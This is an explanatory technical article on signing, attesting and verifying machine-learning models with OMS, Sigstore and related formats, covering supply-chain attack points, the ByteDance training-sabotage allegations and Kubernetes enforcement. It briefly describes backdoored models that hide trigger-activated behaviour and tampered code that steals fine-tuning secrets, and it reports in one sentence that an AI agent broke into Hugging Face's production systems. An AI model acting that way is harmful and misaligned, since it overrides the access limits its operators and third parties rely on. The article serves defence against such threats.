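# Signing and attesting machine-learning models, and recording the configuration of hosted AI services

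## What signatures, attestations and configuration records can show

Model signing means attaching a cryptographic signature to a machine-learning model's files, so that anyone who receives them can check who signed them and whether any byte has changed since. The files, together called the model artifact, are the weights (the numbers that training produces), the configuration, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process), and any program code that ships with them. Engineers took the idea of signing from ordinary software, where publishers have signed their releases for decades. An attestation is a signed statement about the artifact, for instance about the data used to train it or its score on a test.

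With a hosted model, the provider runs the model and customers reach it through an API, so they have no weight files to check. They can still keep a configuration snapshot, which is a dated record of which model they asked for, what the service reported, and which rules governed access.

A team might run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer published the weights for download, on its own servers and call a hosted model for other work. The open-weight model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. If someone complains in March about an answer from January, the team wants to know which model produced it and to convince an auditor who won't take its word for it. How much it can show differs a lot between the two models.

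### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is one word or a 140 GB model. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking models as they load onto graphics processors, gives the two properties that matter: it is hard to find two inputs with the same digest, and hard to find an input that yields a given digest. A team that has the right digest from a source it trusts can therefore download the model from anywhere, hash it and check that the two digests match.

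A digest check is only as reliable as the source of the expected digest. Suppose a download page offers a model file and lists its digest, 2cf2…. An attacker breaks into the web server, replaces the file with an altered one, and changes the listed digest to match the new file, 185f…. When the team downloads the file and hashes it, it gets 185f…, which shows only that the file matches the digest on the page.

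This happened to the Linux Mint operating system in February 2016. Attackers pointed the project's download links at a backdoored copy. According to gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, they also changed the checksum on the site so that the backdoored copy would pass verification.

With a public-key signature, the team no longer has to rely on the page. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one. To sign a file, the publisher hashes it and runs a signing algorithm on the digest and the private key to produce a signature. The team hashes its own copy and runs a verification algorithm on that digest, the signature and the public key. The algorithm accepts only if the digest is the one the publisher signed. An attacker on the web server can replace everything on the page, but without the private key cannot produce a signature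 that verifies with the publisher's public key.

In the Linux Mint attack, the attackers had access to the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in a catalogue of such attacks. A signature check would therefore have failed on the bad copy, but hundreds of people downloaded it. The project signed its releases, but *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* points out that the download page did not mention the signatures or explain how to check them.

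Checking a signature protects a team only if it has the right public key, and a key copied from the same compromised page may be the attacker's. To address this, an authority can issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, organisation or account. The team then has to decide whether it trusts the authority and check that the name is the one it expected. The name check is easy to forget, but without it the certificate offers little protection, because an attacker can get a valid certificate in their own name.

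Private keys also leak, and signatures made with a stolen key pass every check. A transparency log, a public append-only record of signings, can expose the theft but not prevent it. If verifiers require a log entry, the thief has to log a signature publicly for it to be accepted, and a publisher that monitors the log will find the signature it never made. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, combines such a log with short-lived certificates tied to a login identity. Google released a model-signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and recommends Sigstore as the default for signing models.

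Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, concedes that on an ordinary day a signature adds almost nothing visible for teams that already store the digest of everything they install. A stored digest lets a team confirm that the bytes have not changed since it stored the digest. It cannot show whether they were the right bytes to begin with, a question that becomes pressing only once somebody has broken into a build server or a mirror.

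### Attestations and hardware attestations

A bare signature on a file shows that someone with a certain key signed those bytes, but not why. They may have signed because they trained the model, or because it passed a security review. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, describes a bare signature as carrying a single bit of information, so the signer and verifier must agree beforehand on what it means and use a new set of keys for each additional meaning.

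In an attestation, the signer states explicitly what the signature means. The outer layer, called the envelope, carries the signature and contains a statement with two parts. The subject identifies the artifact, usually by digest, and the predicate holds the claim in a named format. The example team might sign a statement with the digest of its 140 GB model as the subject and a test score, the name of the test and the date of the run as the predicate. It can use the same key to sign any number of different predicates.

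"Attestation" has a second meaning in trusted hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes a process in which a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and another party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. In a hardware attestation, the processor signs the evidence, which covers the software loaded on the machine. This kind of attestation concerns one machine at one time, whereas an attestation about a file travels with the file and doesn't show whether any server ever loaded it.

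### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft, among others. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sorts what a signer can state about a model into three kinds:

- Integrity: model X has this digest, as attested by identity A.
- Provenance: process P produced model X from inputs I, as attested by identity A.
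- Other properties: model X has some property, such as a score on a benchmark, as attested by identity A.

A valid signature shows that the signer made a claim, not that the claim is true. In CoSAI's procedure, the consumer first decides whose statements to accept, then checks the signature, and then relies on the content. If a statement turns out to be false, the consumer trusts the signer less. The paper says that consumers "can believe" the content after a valid check, but this holds only as far as the signer is honest and well informed.

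Signatures, attestations and configuration records do not show that a model is safe or free of backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. If the backdoor came in through the training data, the producer may sign everything in good faith. The digest and the provenance record are then both correct, and the record lists the poisoned dataset by name. The benchmark score is also correct, since the benchmark presumably does not contain the trigger. CoSAI accepts that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and asks producers to test as well. If someone later finds that a dataset was bad, the team can use the provenance records to look up every model whose record lists it.

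### Where a model can change

Google describes at least three stages behind a typical application, often handled by different teams or companies: training a large foundation model, fine-tuning it for a task, and building it into a product. Dividing the process more finely gives seven places where someone can alter or swap the model.

1. The training data. Gan and Ghodsi cite work in which an attacker acquires an expired web domain that a published dataset still points to, and can then change the data at will.
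2. The training run. Someone with access to the machines changes the code, the settings or the underlying libraries, and the weights come out wrong from the start.
3. The gap between training and publication. An insider can edit the finished weights before release. CoSAI therefore wants the signature as early as possible, and sees value in a second attestation at publication.
4. The model hub (a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models) and the transfers to and from it. An attacker there can nudge the weights, add a hidden behaviour to the architecture, or exploit the file format so that loading the model runs the attacker's code.
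5. Fine-tuning and conversion. These change the weights legitimately, so the original signature no longer matches and somebody has to sign the result. The accompanying code matters as well: Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, show that tampered model code is enough to steal secrets such as API keys from private fine-tuning data.
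6. The team's own storage. Months can pass between download and loading, and anyone with write access can replace a file in the meantime.
7. The running service. A server may load a different file from the one the team checked. A provider may move a model name to a newer release.

If the developer signs the model right after training and every later user checks the signature just before loading, the check will fail if someone has tampered with the files on the hub, in transit or on disk. Anyone who fine-tunes or converts the model has to repeat the procedure for the new files. The signature doesn't cover the data or the training run, and Google's own guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

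### Sabotage from inside: ByteDance

That assumption can fail. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to ByteDance, the intern tampered with a research project's code in June and July of that year because they were unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and no official projects were affected (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The court of first instance awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026).

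The extent of the sabotage is in dispute. The former intern, Tian Keyu, said on a podcast in October 2026 that he had used a script to stop one fellow intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, and had touched nobody else's experiments. Former colleagues, some using their own names, responded with a long statement alleging nearly five months of sabotage. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), relays the technical detail. The allegations are instructive even if unproven, because signing would have dealt with some of the alleged acts very differently from others.

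The earliest alleged incident concerns a text encoder, the component that turns a written prompt into numbers for an image generator. The colleagues allege that Tian added random noise to its weights and then restored their overall scale so that they would look normal. Another project's training kept failing until someone downloaded a new copy of the encoder from Hugging Face. If the damage was in a stored file, as this fix suggests, comparing its digest with the publisher's would have revealed the change.

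Later, they allege, Tian altered PyTorch, the software library that the whole cluster used for training. One change doubled the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) while the logs still showed normal values. A signature on the resulting model would still have verified, because the tampering affected the model before it was signed. Checking the library files against known digests might have caught the change. Instead, a colleague happened to find altered data-loading code on one machine, and the login records showed that only one person besides the machine's owner had logged in.

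The statement also contains an allegation that one model was swapped for another. Tian was responsible for a large image model, and colleagues tested what they thought was its current version on an internal server. They now say it was PixArt, an openly available model, packaged so that the engineers who deployed it could not see inside. A signature from Tian would not have helped, because the team would have authorised him to sign. It would have been much harder for him to supply an attestation that the training system issued automatically and that linked the deployed file to an actual training run.

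Gan and Ghodsi list the ByteDance sabotage among attacks that were possible because nobody verified the artifacts. That explanation fits the encoder well but fits the altered library rather poorly.

### What evidence each situation allows

How much of this a team can use depends on how it came by the model.

| Situation | What the team holds | Feasible evidence | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
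| It trained the model | Data, code, logs, weights | Its own signature from the end of training; attestations about data, process and test scores; hardware attestation of a suitable server | Its own staff and training machines |
| It downloaded the model | The files, plus any statements the publisher attached | A check of the publisher's signature, if there is one; its own digests from the day of download; attestations about its own tests and conversions; hardware attestation of a suitable server | The publisher's account of data and training |
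| It only calls the model | Requests, responses, account settings | A signed configuration snapshot; saved answers to repeated test prompts; hardware attestation only if the provider offers it | The provider's word about which model ran |

The example team downloaded its 140 GB model. If the developer signed the files, the team can use the signature to trace its copy to the developer. If not, the team can hash the files on arrival and sign the resulting list of files and digests, called a manifest. It can then show that its stored copy still matches the files it received, but not that those were the files the developer released. If the team fine-tunes the model, it becomes the producer of the new weights and can attest fully to the fine-tuning, but this doesn't improve the documentation of the original model.

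For the hosted model, the team starts with the identifier it sends in each request. Some identifiers are pinned versions, which the provider says refer to one fixed release. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer release. The team can record the identifier and what the service reported, then sign the record. The signature is as cryptographically sound as any other, but in CoSAI's terms the claim is "the service reported version V, as attested by the customer", and the customer has never seen the weights. An auditor who accepts the record learns what the provider reported in January but has only the provider's word that the report was true.

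## Signing a model: hashing its files, writing the manifest and choosing a key

If the developer of the 140 GB model never signed it, the example team can sign its own copy on the day it arrives. It first has to reduce a directory of large files to a list of digests without leaving out anything that affects how the model behaves. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a specification for that list and for the signature over it. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of open-source software. A free tool called model-signing implements it, and with the default settings the whole job takes one command:

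```
model_signing sign example-70b --signature model.sig
```

A developer who publishes a new model runs the same command.

### Choosing the files

Suppose the directory `example-70b` holds eleven files. Seven contain the weights, at 20 GB each. Hugging Face recommends files of about that size, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The four small files are the configuration, two tokenizer files, and an index that records which weight file holds which part of the network. The signature should cover all eleven files. One of the tokenizer files usually contains the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model receives. An attacker who edits the template can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights.

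By default, the tool leaves `.git` and three related paths out of the manifest, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. A directory downloaded with git contains a `.git` folder, which holds the version history and often a second copy of the weights, and its contents can change when somebody runs a git command. The manifest also can't list the signature file, because that file would have to contain its own digest.

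It is less obvious whether the model signature should cover attestations that people add later, such as security scan results. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, project contributor ralphbean argues that it should not, because some projects collect attestations in one growing file, and each addition would change that file's digest and break the signature on the whole model. However, someone can then delete an attestation without the model signature failing, so a consumer who needs a particular attestation has to require it separately.

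Since version 1.1, the tool has recorded excluded paths in the signature and skipped them automatically at verification, so anything later added or changed at those paths goes unchecked. A publisher might exclude the README so that correcting a typo doesn't break the signature, which is fairly harmless provided nobody copies commands from it. But excluding a Python file that the model loads would defeat the purpose of signing.

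The tool stops with an error when it finds a symbolic link (a directory entry that points to a file stored elsewhere), unless the signer allows such links. The Hugging Face download cache uses them, so teams run into this error when they sign directly from the cache. The simplest fix is to download the model into an ordinary directory and sign it there.

### Hashing the files and computing a root digest

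The tool hashes each file with SHA-256 unless the signer picks BLAKE2 or BLAKE3. It normally reads about 1 MB at a time, so a 20 GB file does not have to fit in memory.

The signer can also split the files into fixed-size pieces, called shards, and hash several at once. Hashing the example model by file gives 11 digests. Hashing it in 1 GB shards gives 144, because each weight file yields 20 and each small file one. The project previously used shards of about 1 MB, which would have given about 140,000 digests. According to *change default shard size to 1GB*, by the contributor spencerschrock (2025), the larger size cut manifests by 99.9% and made the work 5% to 87% faster, depending on the model. With BLAKE3, the tool ignores the shard setting because the algorithm already runs in parallel.

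The list then needs a canonical form, meaning a fixed order and layout, because two computers may read the same directory in different orders. The tool sorts the entries by name, joins their digests and hashes the result to get the root digest, a single value that identifies all 140 GB. CoSAI suggests computing a root digest so that other documents, such as a record of how the model was made, can use it to refer to the model.

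The root digest depends on the hashing settings as well as the files, so if one team hashes by file and another by shard, they get different root digests for identical models. Anyone who records a root digest should record the hashing method with it.

### The statement

The list and the root digest go into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. For the example model it looks roughly like this, with made-up digests and most entries cut:

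```json
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b",
      "digest": { "sha256": "7be04c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", ".github", ".gitignore"]
    },
    "resources": [
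      { "name": "config.json",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "51d2a9..." },
      { "name": "model-00001-of-00007.safetensors",
        "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "e09a37..." },
      ...
    ]
  }
}
```

- `_type` identifies the version of the in-toto statement format.
- `subject` names the model and gives its root digest. The name comes from the directory and is only a label.
- `predicateType` tells the verifier how to read the rest. Here it marks the statement as a model signature.
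- `serialization` records the hashing settings, so that the verifier can hash its own copy in the same way.
- `resources` is the manifest itself, with one entry for each file or shard.

In the current format, the `subject` field holds the root hash of the model, as ralphbean describes in *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*. The README of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) instead describes the subjects as "a list of (file path, digest) pairs", which matches a design that the project tried and dropped.

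Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF working group behind OMS, wrote code for both designs on the same day in July 2024. *Add in-toto format for items with hash of hashes* uses one hash of all the file hashes as the subject, and the verifier checks the individual files against a separate list. *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects* makes each file a separate subject. Maruseac warned that some general-purpose verifiers only check whether a given file's digest appears among the subjects. Such a verifier would accept a directory with a file missing or with the names of two files swapped.

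The later documentation is consistent with the root-hash design. Sigstore's *model_signing* reference for version 1.1.1 places the model's components in the predicate. Hsiang-Jen Li's tutorial *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (2025) lists the verifier's steps, which include comparing the resources list and then a global digest.

The root digest is a hash of hashes, so it covers the files' contents but not their names, and renaming a file can leave the digest unchanged. Full verification still detects the change because the signed `resources` list includes the names, but comparing root digests alone may not.

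### The envelope and the bundle

The statement goes into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), a small JSON format that holds the payload, a label for the payload's type, and the signature. The signer does not sign the payload on its own. The tool first builds a longer string, called the pre-authentication encoding, and signs that. For a statement of 2,000 bytes the string begins:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 2000 {"_type": ...
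```

The numbers 28 and 2000 are the lengths of the type label and the statement, and they mark exactly where each part ends. The signature covers the label, so an attacker cannot present the same bytes as a different kind of document. The envelope also carries the exact bytes of the statement, so the verifier can check the signature before it interprets any JSON. If the verifier had to rebuild the JSON first, an extra space could make a valid signature fail.

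The outermost layer is the Sigstore bundle, which OMS uses even for signers who don't use Sigstore. It adds the verification material, meaning whatever a verifier needs besides the model and its own trust settings. According to Red Hat, this is the public key for a bare key, the chain of certificates up to the issuing authority for a certificate, and the short-lived certificate and log entry details for Sigstore. With the certificate and log entry inside the bundle, a verifier can work offline, as Tekton's *OCI Storage Encoding Format* notes about the bundle format in general.

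A public key in the bundle may belong to an attacker, just like one on a compromised download page, so the verifier supplies the expected key or identity to the tool separately.

The example model's bundle is a few kilobytes. The tool saves it as `model.sig`, and the team stores it beside the model. Anyone can decode the payload with standard command-line tools and read the manifest.

### One signature in a separate file

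The team could instead sign each of the eleven files separately. Consumers could still detect a change to any file, but they could not confirm that the files belong together. Suppose the developer releases version 2 of the model to fix a flaw in version 1's chat template, and an attacker serves the new weights with the old template. Every check passes because each file has a genuine signature from the developer. With a single signature over the manifest, the check fails because the old template's digest is not in the version 2 manifest. CoSAI and Red Hat both warn about such mixing. Separate signatures would also require every consumer to fetch and check eleven signatures instead of one.

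A manifest lets the verifier check only the files it uses. CoSAI's example is a hub that offers the same model in several file formats, of which a user needs one. Signing the digest of a single archive would keep the files together, but a user who needs only some of them would have to download and hash all 140 GB.

Red Hat adds two objections to the archive that are weaker than they look. The first is that a small edit forces the publisher to sign again, but a manifest must be signed again too. The manifest's advantage is that unchanged files keep their digests and users need not download them again. The second objection is that checking an archive means loading all of it into memory, but a program can avoid this by hashing the archive piece by piece.

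The signature is detached, meaning it is stored in a separate file from the model. Embedding it would require a different method for each model format, and CoSAI points out that the number of formats keeps growing. Embedding would also change the model file and therefore its digest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues stress in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that a detached signature allows verification without repackaging the model. However, people lose the separate file, and if someone copies the weights to another server without `model.sig`, the signed model looks just like an unsigned one.

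### OMS and the older formats

CoSAI recommends OMS over several established formats, though some of its reasons are better than others.

The Notary Project signs container images, the packages in which many companies deploy software. CoSAI objects that Notary requires Docker or similar tools, while most machine-learning developers share models as ordinary files. CoSAI also claims, without giving measurements, that Notary does not scale to large models. A team that already ships its models as container images can reasonably use Notary, and CoSAI agrees that it fits well there. CoSAI considers AWS Signer convenient for a team that runs everything on Amazon's cloud, though it ties the team to that cloud.

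PKCS#7 is an older signature format, common in corporate certificate systems. CoSAI criticises it for large signatures and slow performance. These seem minor problems for models, since the signature is still tiny next to a 140 GB model and hashing takes just as long in any format. A stronger reason to prefer OMS is that PKCS#7 does not define a manifest for a model, so each publisher would have to invent one and each consumer would need software to read it. PKCS#7 makes sense if a company's existing systems accept nothing else.

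COSE is a compact binary format for signatures, but CoSAI considers it complex to implement outside systems that already use the same binary encoding. It suits small devices, and it also suits teams that must submit records to the kind of transparency service the IETF is standardising as SCITT, because those services take COSE statements. A COSE statement can hold just the digest of content kept elsewhere, so a team could make an OMS signature for the model and register its digest with such a service.

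C2PA was designed to record the origin of photos and videos, and CoSAI finds that it offers more than a model signature needs. The core C2PA specification has no dedicated way to embed a record in a model file, according to the documentation of *c2pa ml*, a software library that adds one. Embedding the record changes the file, so a publisher who wants both a C2PA record and an OMS signature has to embed the record before computing the OMS digests. This may be worthwhile for a company that already attaches C2PA records to the images its models generate.

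### How Sigstore signs without a stored key

OMS doesn't prescribe a kind of key. The tool's default is Sigstore, where the signer never keeps a private key at all. The tool creates a new one for each signature and then discards it:

1. The tool hashes the model and builds the statement.
2. The signer proves their identity. A person logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated job uses a workload identity, which the platform it runs on confirms. The tool supports GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite for this. In both cases it receives an identity token, a short-lived message in which the provider confirms who is asking.
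3. The tool generates a key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the envelope and discards the private key.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
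6. The tool writes the signature, the certificate and the proof into the bundle.

The tool finishes hashing the files before it requests the certificate, which matters for a large model. A disk that reads 200 MB per second needs almost twelve minutes to read 140 GB, which is longer than the certificate lasts. If a team fetches an identity token in advance and passes it to the tool, the token may still expire during the hashing.

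Most people check the signature long after the certificate has expired. They can still verify it because the bundle includes evidence of when the model was signed, and the verifier checks that the certificate was valid at that time.

The team no longer has to guard a key, but it relies on the login provider and on Sigstore's operators. A dishonest or compromised certificate authority could issue a certificate in the team's name. Verifiers get the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor from what Sigstore's *Security model* calls the trust root, a protected collection of keys that client software can fetch automatically.

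### Comparing the ways to sign

| Method | What the signer must protect | What the verifier needs | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore with a personal login | The login account | The expected account and login provider | Individuals and small projects |
| Sigstore with a workload identity | The automated job and the right to change it | The expected job and platform | Regular automated releases |
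| Private Sigstore instance | The accounts, plus the instance's own servers and keys | The instance's trust file and the expected identity | Companies that sign a lot and want no public entries |
| Organisation's certificate | A private key and the issuing authority | The authority's root certificate | Companies with a working certificate system |
| Bare key | A private key file | The public key, from a trusted source | Tests and small closed groups |
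| Hardware key through PKCS#11 | The device and its PIN | The public key or root certificate | A few valuable signatures a year |

For signing a published model, a workload identity is usually better than a personal login. Verifiers who expect one employee's email address have to change their settings when that person leaves. A GitHub job's identity is made up of the repository, the workflow file (the script that defines the job) and the branch, which can all stay the same when an employee leaves. But anyone who can edit the workflow on that branch can sign with that identity, so the team has to restrict who can edit it.

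A private Sigstore instance has its own certificate authority and log. Signers and verifiers pass the tool a file with the instance's addresses and public keys. Running these services takes work, though companies can buy a supported version, Red Hat's Trusted Artifact Signer. It can now sign and verify models, according to Red Hat's *Release Notes*. The private log is weaker evidence for outsiders than the public one, because the company that signs the models also runs the log.

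An organisation's certificate links the key to a company name that other people already recognise. Red Hat cautions that many companies have policies against self-signed certificates, where the signer vouches for itself. The team can create a bare key pair with two OpenSSL commands, but it has no name attached, so the verifier learns only that the holder of the private key signed.

PKCS#11 is a standard interface to devices that keep a private key inside them, such as USB security keys and hardware security modules. The tool has supported it since version 1.1. It accepts keys on the elliptic curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, and the signer exports the public key to a file for verifiers. An attacker cannot copy the private key from the device, but one who controls the computer while the device is plugged in and unlocked can use it to sign anything. Verification works exactly as it does for a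 bare key, so a verifier cannot tell from the signature whether the signer used a device.

Maruseac recommended Sigstore in an interview with OpenSSF in July 2026, because signers who use it don't have to worry about leaks and revocation. He described the other methods as a stopgap for organisations that haven't adopted Sigstore or don't want to change their signing system while they add models to it. For the example team, a workload identity on the public instance is a sensible choice, because the model is public and the team has nothing to hide about using it.

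### Leaked keys, expired certificates and secret names

A leaked bare key is the hardest case to repair. The bundle doesn't show when a signature was made, so verifiers can't tell a forgery from the team's own older signatures. The team has to tell every verifier to reject the key, then distribute a new one and sign all its models again. If the team used an organisation's certificate, the authority can revoke it, but this helps only if verifiers check for revocation.

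Sigstore leaves no stored key to steal, so an attacker targets the login account or the automated job instead and can get valid certificates for as long as they control it. Short-lived certificates would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack, although CoSAI cites it as an example of what they would prevent. The attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company's own process then signed the result.

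Log monitoring exposes a signature that a rogue insider makes in the company's name, but doesn't prevent it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the post that launched version 1.0, overstates this protection when it says that monitoring stops such an insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

The team also has to monitor the log for entries under its own identity. The tool's README advises this and describes a monitor, still under development, that runs on GitHub Actions. The team should compare the entries with its own list of releases. If it signed three models in May and the log shows four entries, somebody else may have used its identity. The team then has to secure the account or job and tell consumers which model to reject. The forged signature will keep passing verification after the certificate expires, because it dates from the minutes when the certificate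 was valid.

Expiry causes more trouble with ordinary certificates, which typically last a year or more. The bundle then contains the certificate chain but no log entry, as Red Hat describes, so once the certificate has expired, a verifier has no independent evidence that the team signed before that date. The team can sign its models again before each expiry, or keep a timestamp from a separate trusted service.

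Secrecy is a problem mainly on the public log. A company may want to sign a model months before announcing it. The log's entry type for DSSE envelopes does not store the statement, according to the code change *fix: Switch to newer DSSE rekor type*, so the model's name and file list stay out of the log. But the log does store the certificate, which contains the signer's identity. If the company has named the repository or branch after the unreleased model, signing makes the name public, and the company can't delete the entry. Even with a neutral name, outsiders can see when the company signs. The company can use neutral names, or it can sign with a private instance or a hardware key during development and sign again with the public instance on release day.

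### Post-quantum signatures

The tool signs with elliptic-curve keys, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key. In August 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published two signature standards designed to resist this attack, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing*, the reference for the tool's signing options, lists neither as a signing method.

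Quantum computers threaten SHA-256 far less, so today's manifests should remain usable. A team can sign them again with a newer algorithm once the tool supports one, as long as it does so before anyone can forge the old signatures. If a signature must still be trusted decades from now, the team can already use other software to sign the same statement a second time. The second signature needs its own file because a Sigstore bundle may contain only one, although DSSE permits several in one envelope. Current OMS verifiers would ignore the extra file.

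### Versions of the tool

OpenSSF announced version 1.0 on 4 April 2025. Some early adopters were already using one of the experimental formats, and Maruseac concedes that 1.0 caused them compatibility problems. NVIDIA was probably one of these early adopters, since CoSAI says it has signed every new model in its catalogue since March 2025, before the stable release. Version 1.0.1 restored support for verifying the older signatures.

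It also fixed a serious bug, recorded in Sigstore's *Releases*. When verification failed, the command-line tool went on to report that it had passed and returned a success code, so a script that relied on version 1.0 would have accepted an altered model.

A couple of months after 1.0, the working group published OMS as a specification separate from the tool. The tool is written in Python, and Maruseac explains that people who work with containers or high-performance training may prefer Go, C++ or Rust. There is now a Go version, *model transparency go*. Red Hat distributes its own build as a technology preview with its own version numbers. Its 1.0.1, released in April 2026 according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, is easy to confuse with the original project's 1.0.1.

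Version 1.1 followed in October 2025 and added support for hardware keys, private Sigstore instances and BLAKE3. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October, fixed a bug that made the library fail with its default signing settings. The package index still labels the software alpha, though the project calls its API stable. In July 2026 Maruseac announced that 1.2 would come soon, but 1.1.1 is the newest version in the project's release notes. A team setting up signing should start with 1.1.1 or later and upgrade any machine that still verifies models with 1.0.

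## Verifying a model before it is loaded

A signature protects the example team only if the team's servers check it and refuse to load the model when the check fails. The tool can sign a model without any settings, but the verifier has to configure the check. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the README of a fork of the tool, explains that verification has no sensible default.

### The verifier's steps

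1. The team decides whose signature it will accept. For Sigstore this means an identity, such as an email address or an automated job, together with the login provider that confirms it. For other methods it means a public key or an authority's root certificate.
2. The tool checks the signature on the statement. For a Sigstore signature it also checks the Fulcio certificate and the Rekor log entry, as Red Hat describes.
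3. The tool hashes the files on disk with the settings it finds in the statement.
4. It compares the new digests with the signed list and fails if a file is missing, extra or different.
5. The team applies its own rules about which signed models it will run.

The signature check needs only the small bundle, so a forged signature fails within seconds, before the tool reads any of the 140 GB.

The team has to specify which login provider it expects, as well as which identity. According to Sigstore, Fulcio accepts a valid token from any provider it trusts as enough proof of identity. If the team checks only the email address, it relies on every one of those providers not to issue a token with that address to anyone else.

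Local rules matter because a valid signature may belong to an old release with a known flaw. The team can record the root digest of the release it approved and reject everything else from the same signer. It might also require a certain licence or a recent malware scan. CoSAI leaves such rules to the consumer and argues that this makes it easier to react to an attack. For example, the team can remove a compromised signer from its list the same day. If the team serves a quantized copy of the model, whose weights have fewer bits each, the original signature won't match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap.

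### IBM's command for its Granite models

IBM signs its Granite language models and publishes instructions for checking them. Here is the command with the options reordered and the address of the login service replaced:

```
model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
  --identity_provider <IBM's login service> \
  --signature model.sig \
  --ignore-paths .git --ignore-paths .gitattributes
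```

The dot stands for the current directory, which holds the model. The two identity options make the tool accept only a certificate that names this address and was issued through a login at IBM's own service. An attacker with a Google or GitHub account can get a valid certificate, but the tool will reject it. The last two options probably change nothing, because the tool already skips those paths by default.

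Before the check, IBM asks users to run three Git LFS commands. Git LFS is a Git extension that stores large files separately and leaves a small text file, called a pointer, in place of each one until the user downloads the real file. A directory of pointers has the right file names but the wrong digests.

The text of the instructions mentions version 1.0.1 of the tool, but the install command fetches 1.1.1. The text also writes the email address in lower case, unlike the command. A plain string comparison would treat the two as different identities, so it is safer to copy the command. The option `--identity_provider` has an underscore in Sigstore's release 1.1.1 and a hyphen in the newer securesign README. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. A team that puts the command in a script should also pin the tool's version.

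The team should also test that the check fails when it should. It can change one character in a copy of `config.json` and run the command, then restore the file and run the command again with a wrong identity. Both runs should return an error code. Version 1.0 of the tool would have failed this test because of the bug that reported success after a failed check.

### When to verify

A hub can check the signature when the developer uploads the model and show the result to everyone. That saves users work, but they have to trust the hub. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. Users who had a publisher's signature for a model could have checked for themselves whether it had been tampered with.

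Verifying a model on download catches changes made on the hub or in transit, but not changes made later in the team's own storage.

A cluster can verify a model when it starts a server, so the check can detect changes made while the model was in storage. The check applies only to workloads covered by the cluster's rules, so a server started outside those rules may load an unverified model.

The loading program can also verify the model immediately before loading it. If the program reads each file twice, first to hash it and then to load it, an attacker with write access can swap the file between the two reads. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The team can remove most of the risk by copying the files to storage that the server can only read and verifying them there. To remove it entirely, the program has to read each file into memory once, hash those bytes, and load the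 model from the same bytes.

The example team could reasonably run a full check when it downloads the model and another each time a server starts. The first check lets the team find a problem while it still has time to fetch a good copy.

### Enforcement in Kubernetes

Many companies use Kubernetes to run containers across a cluster of machines. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods. Before it creates a pod, it can pass the request to other programs, which may change or refuse it. This stage is called admission.

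Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on, the model validation operator, for models stored as ordinary files on a shared volume. The team writes a policy with the paths to the model and its signature, and the expected identity and provider, and puts a label on each pod that uses the model. When someone creates a labelled pod, the operator adds an init container, which must run the same verification command as above before the main container can start. If the command fails, the model server never starts.

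The operator ignores pods without the label, so anyone who can create pods can skip the check by leaving it off. Adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. In the version Sigstore describes, each namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) can have only one policy. Sigstore calls the software alpha, although Red Hat lists the operator in its catalogue.

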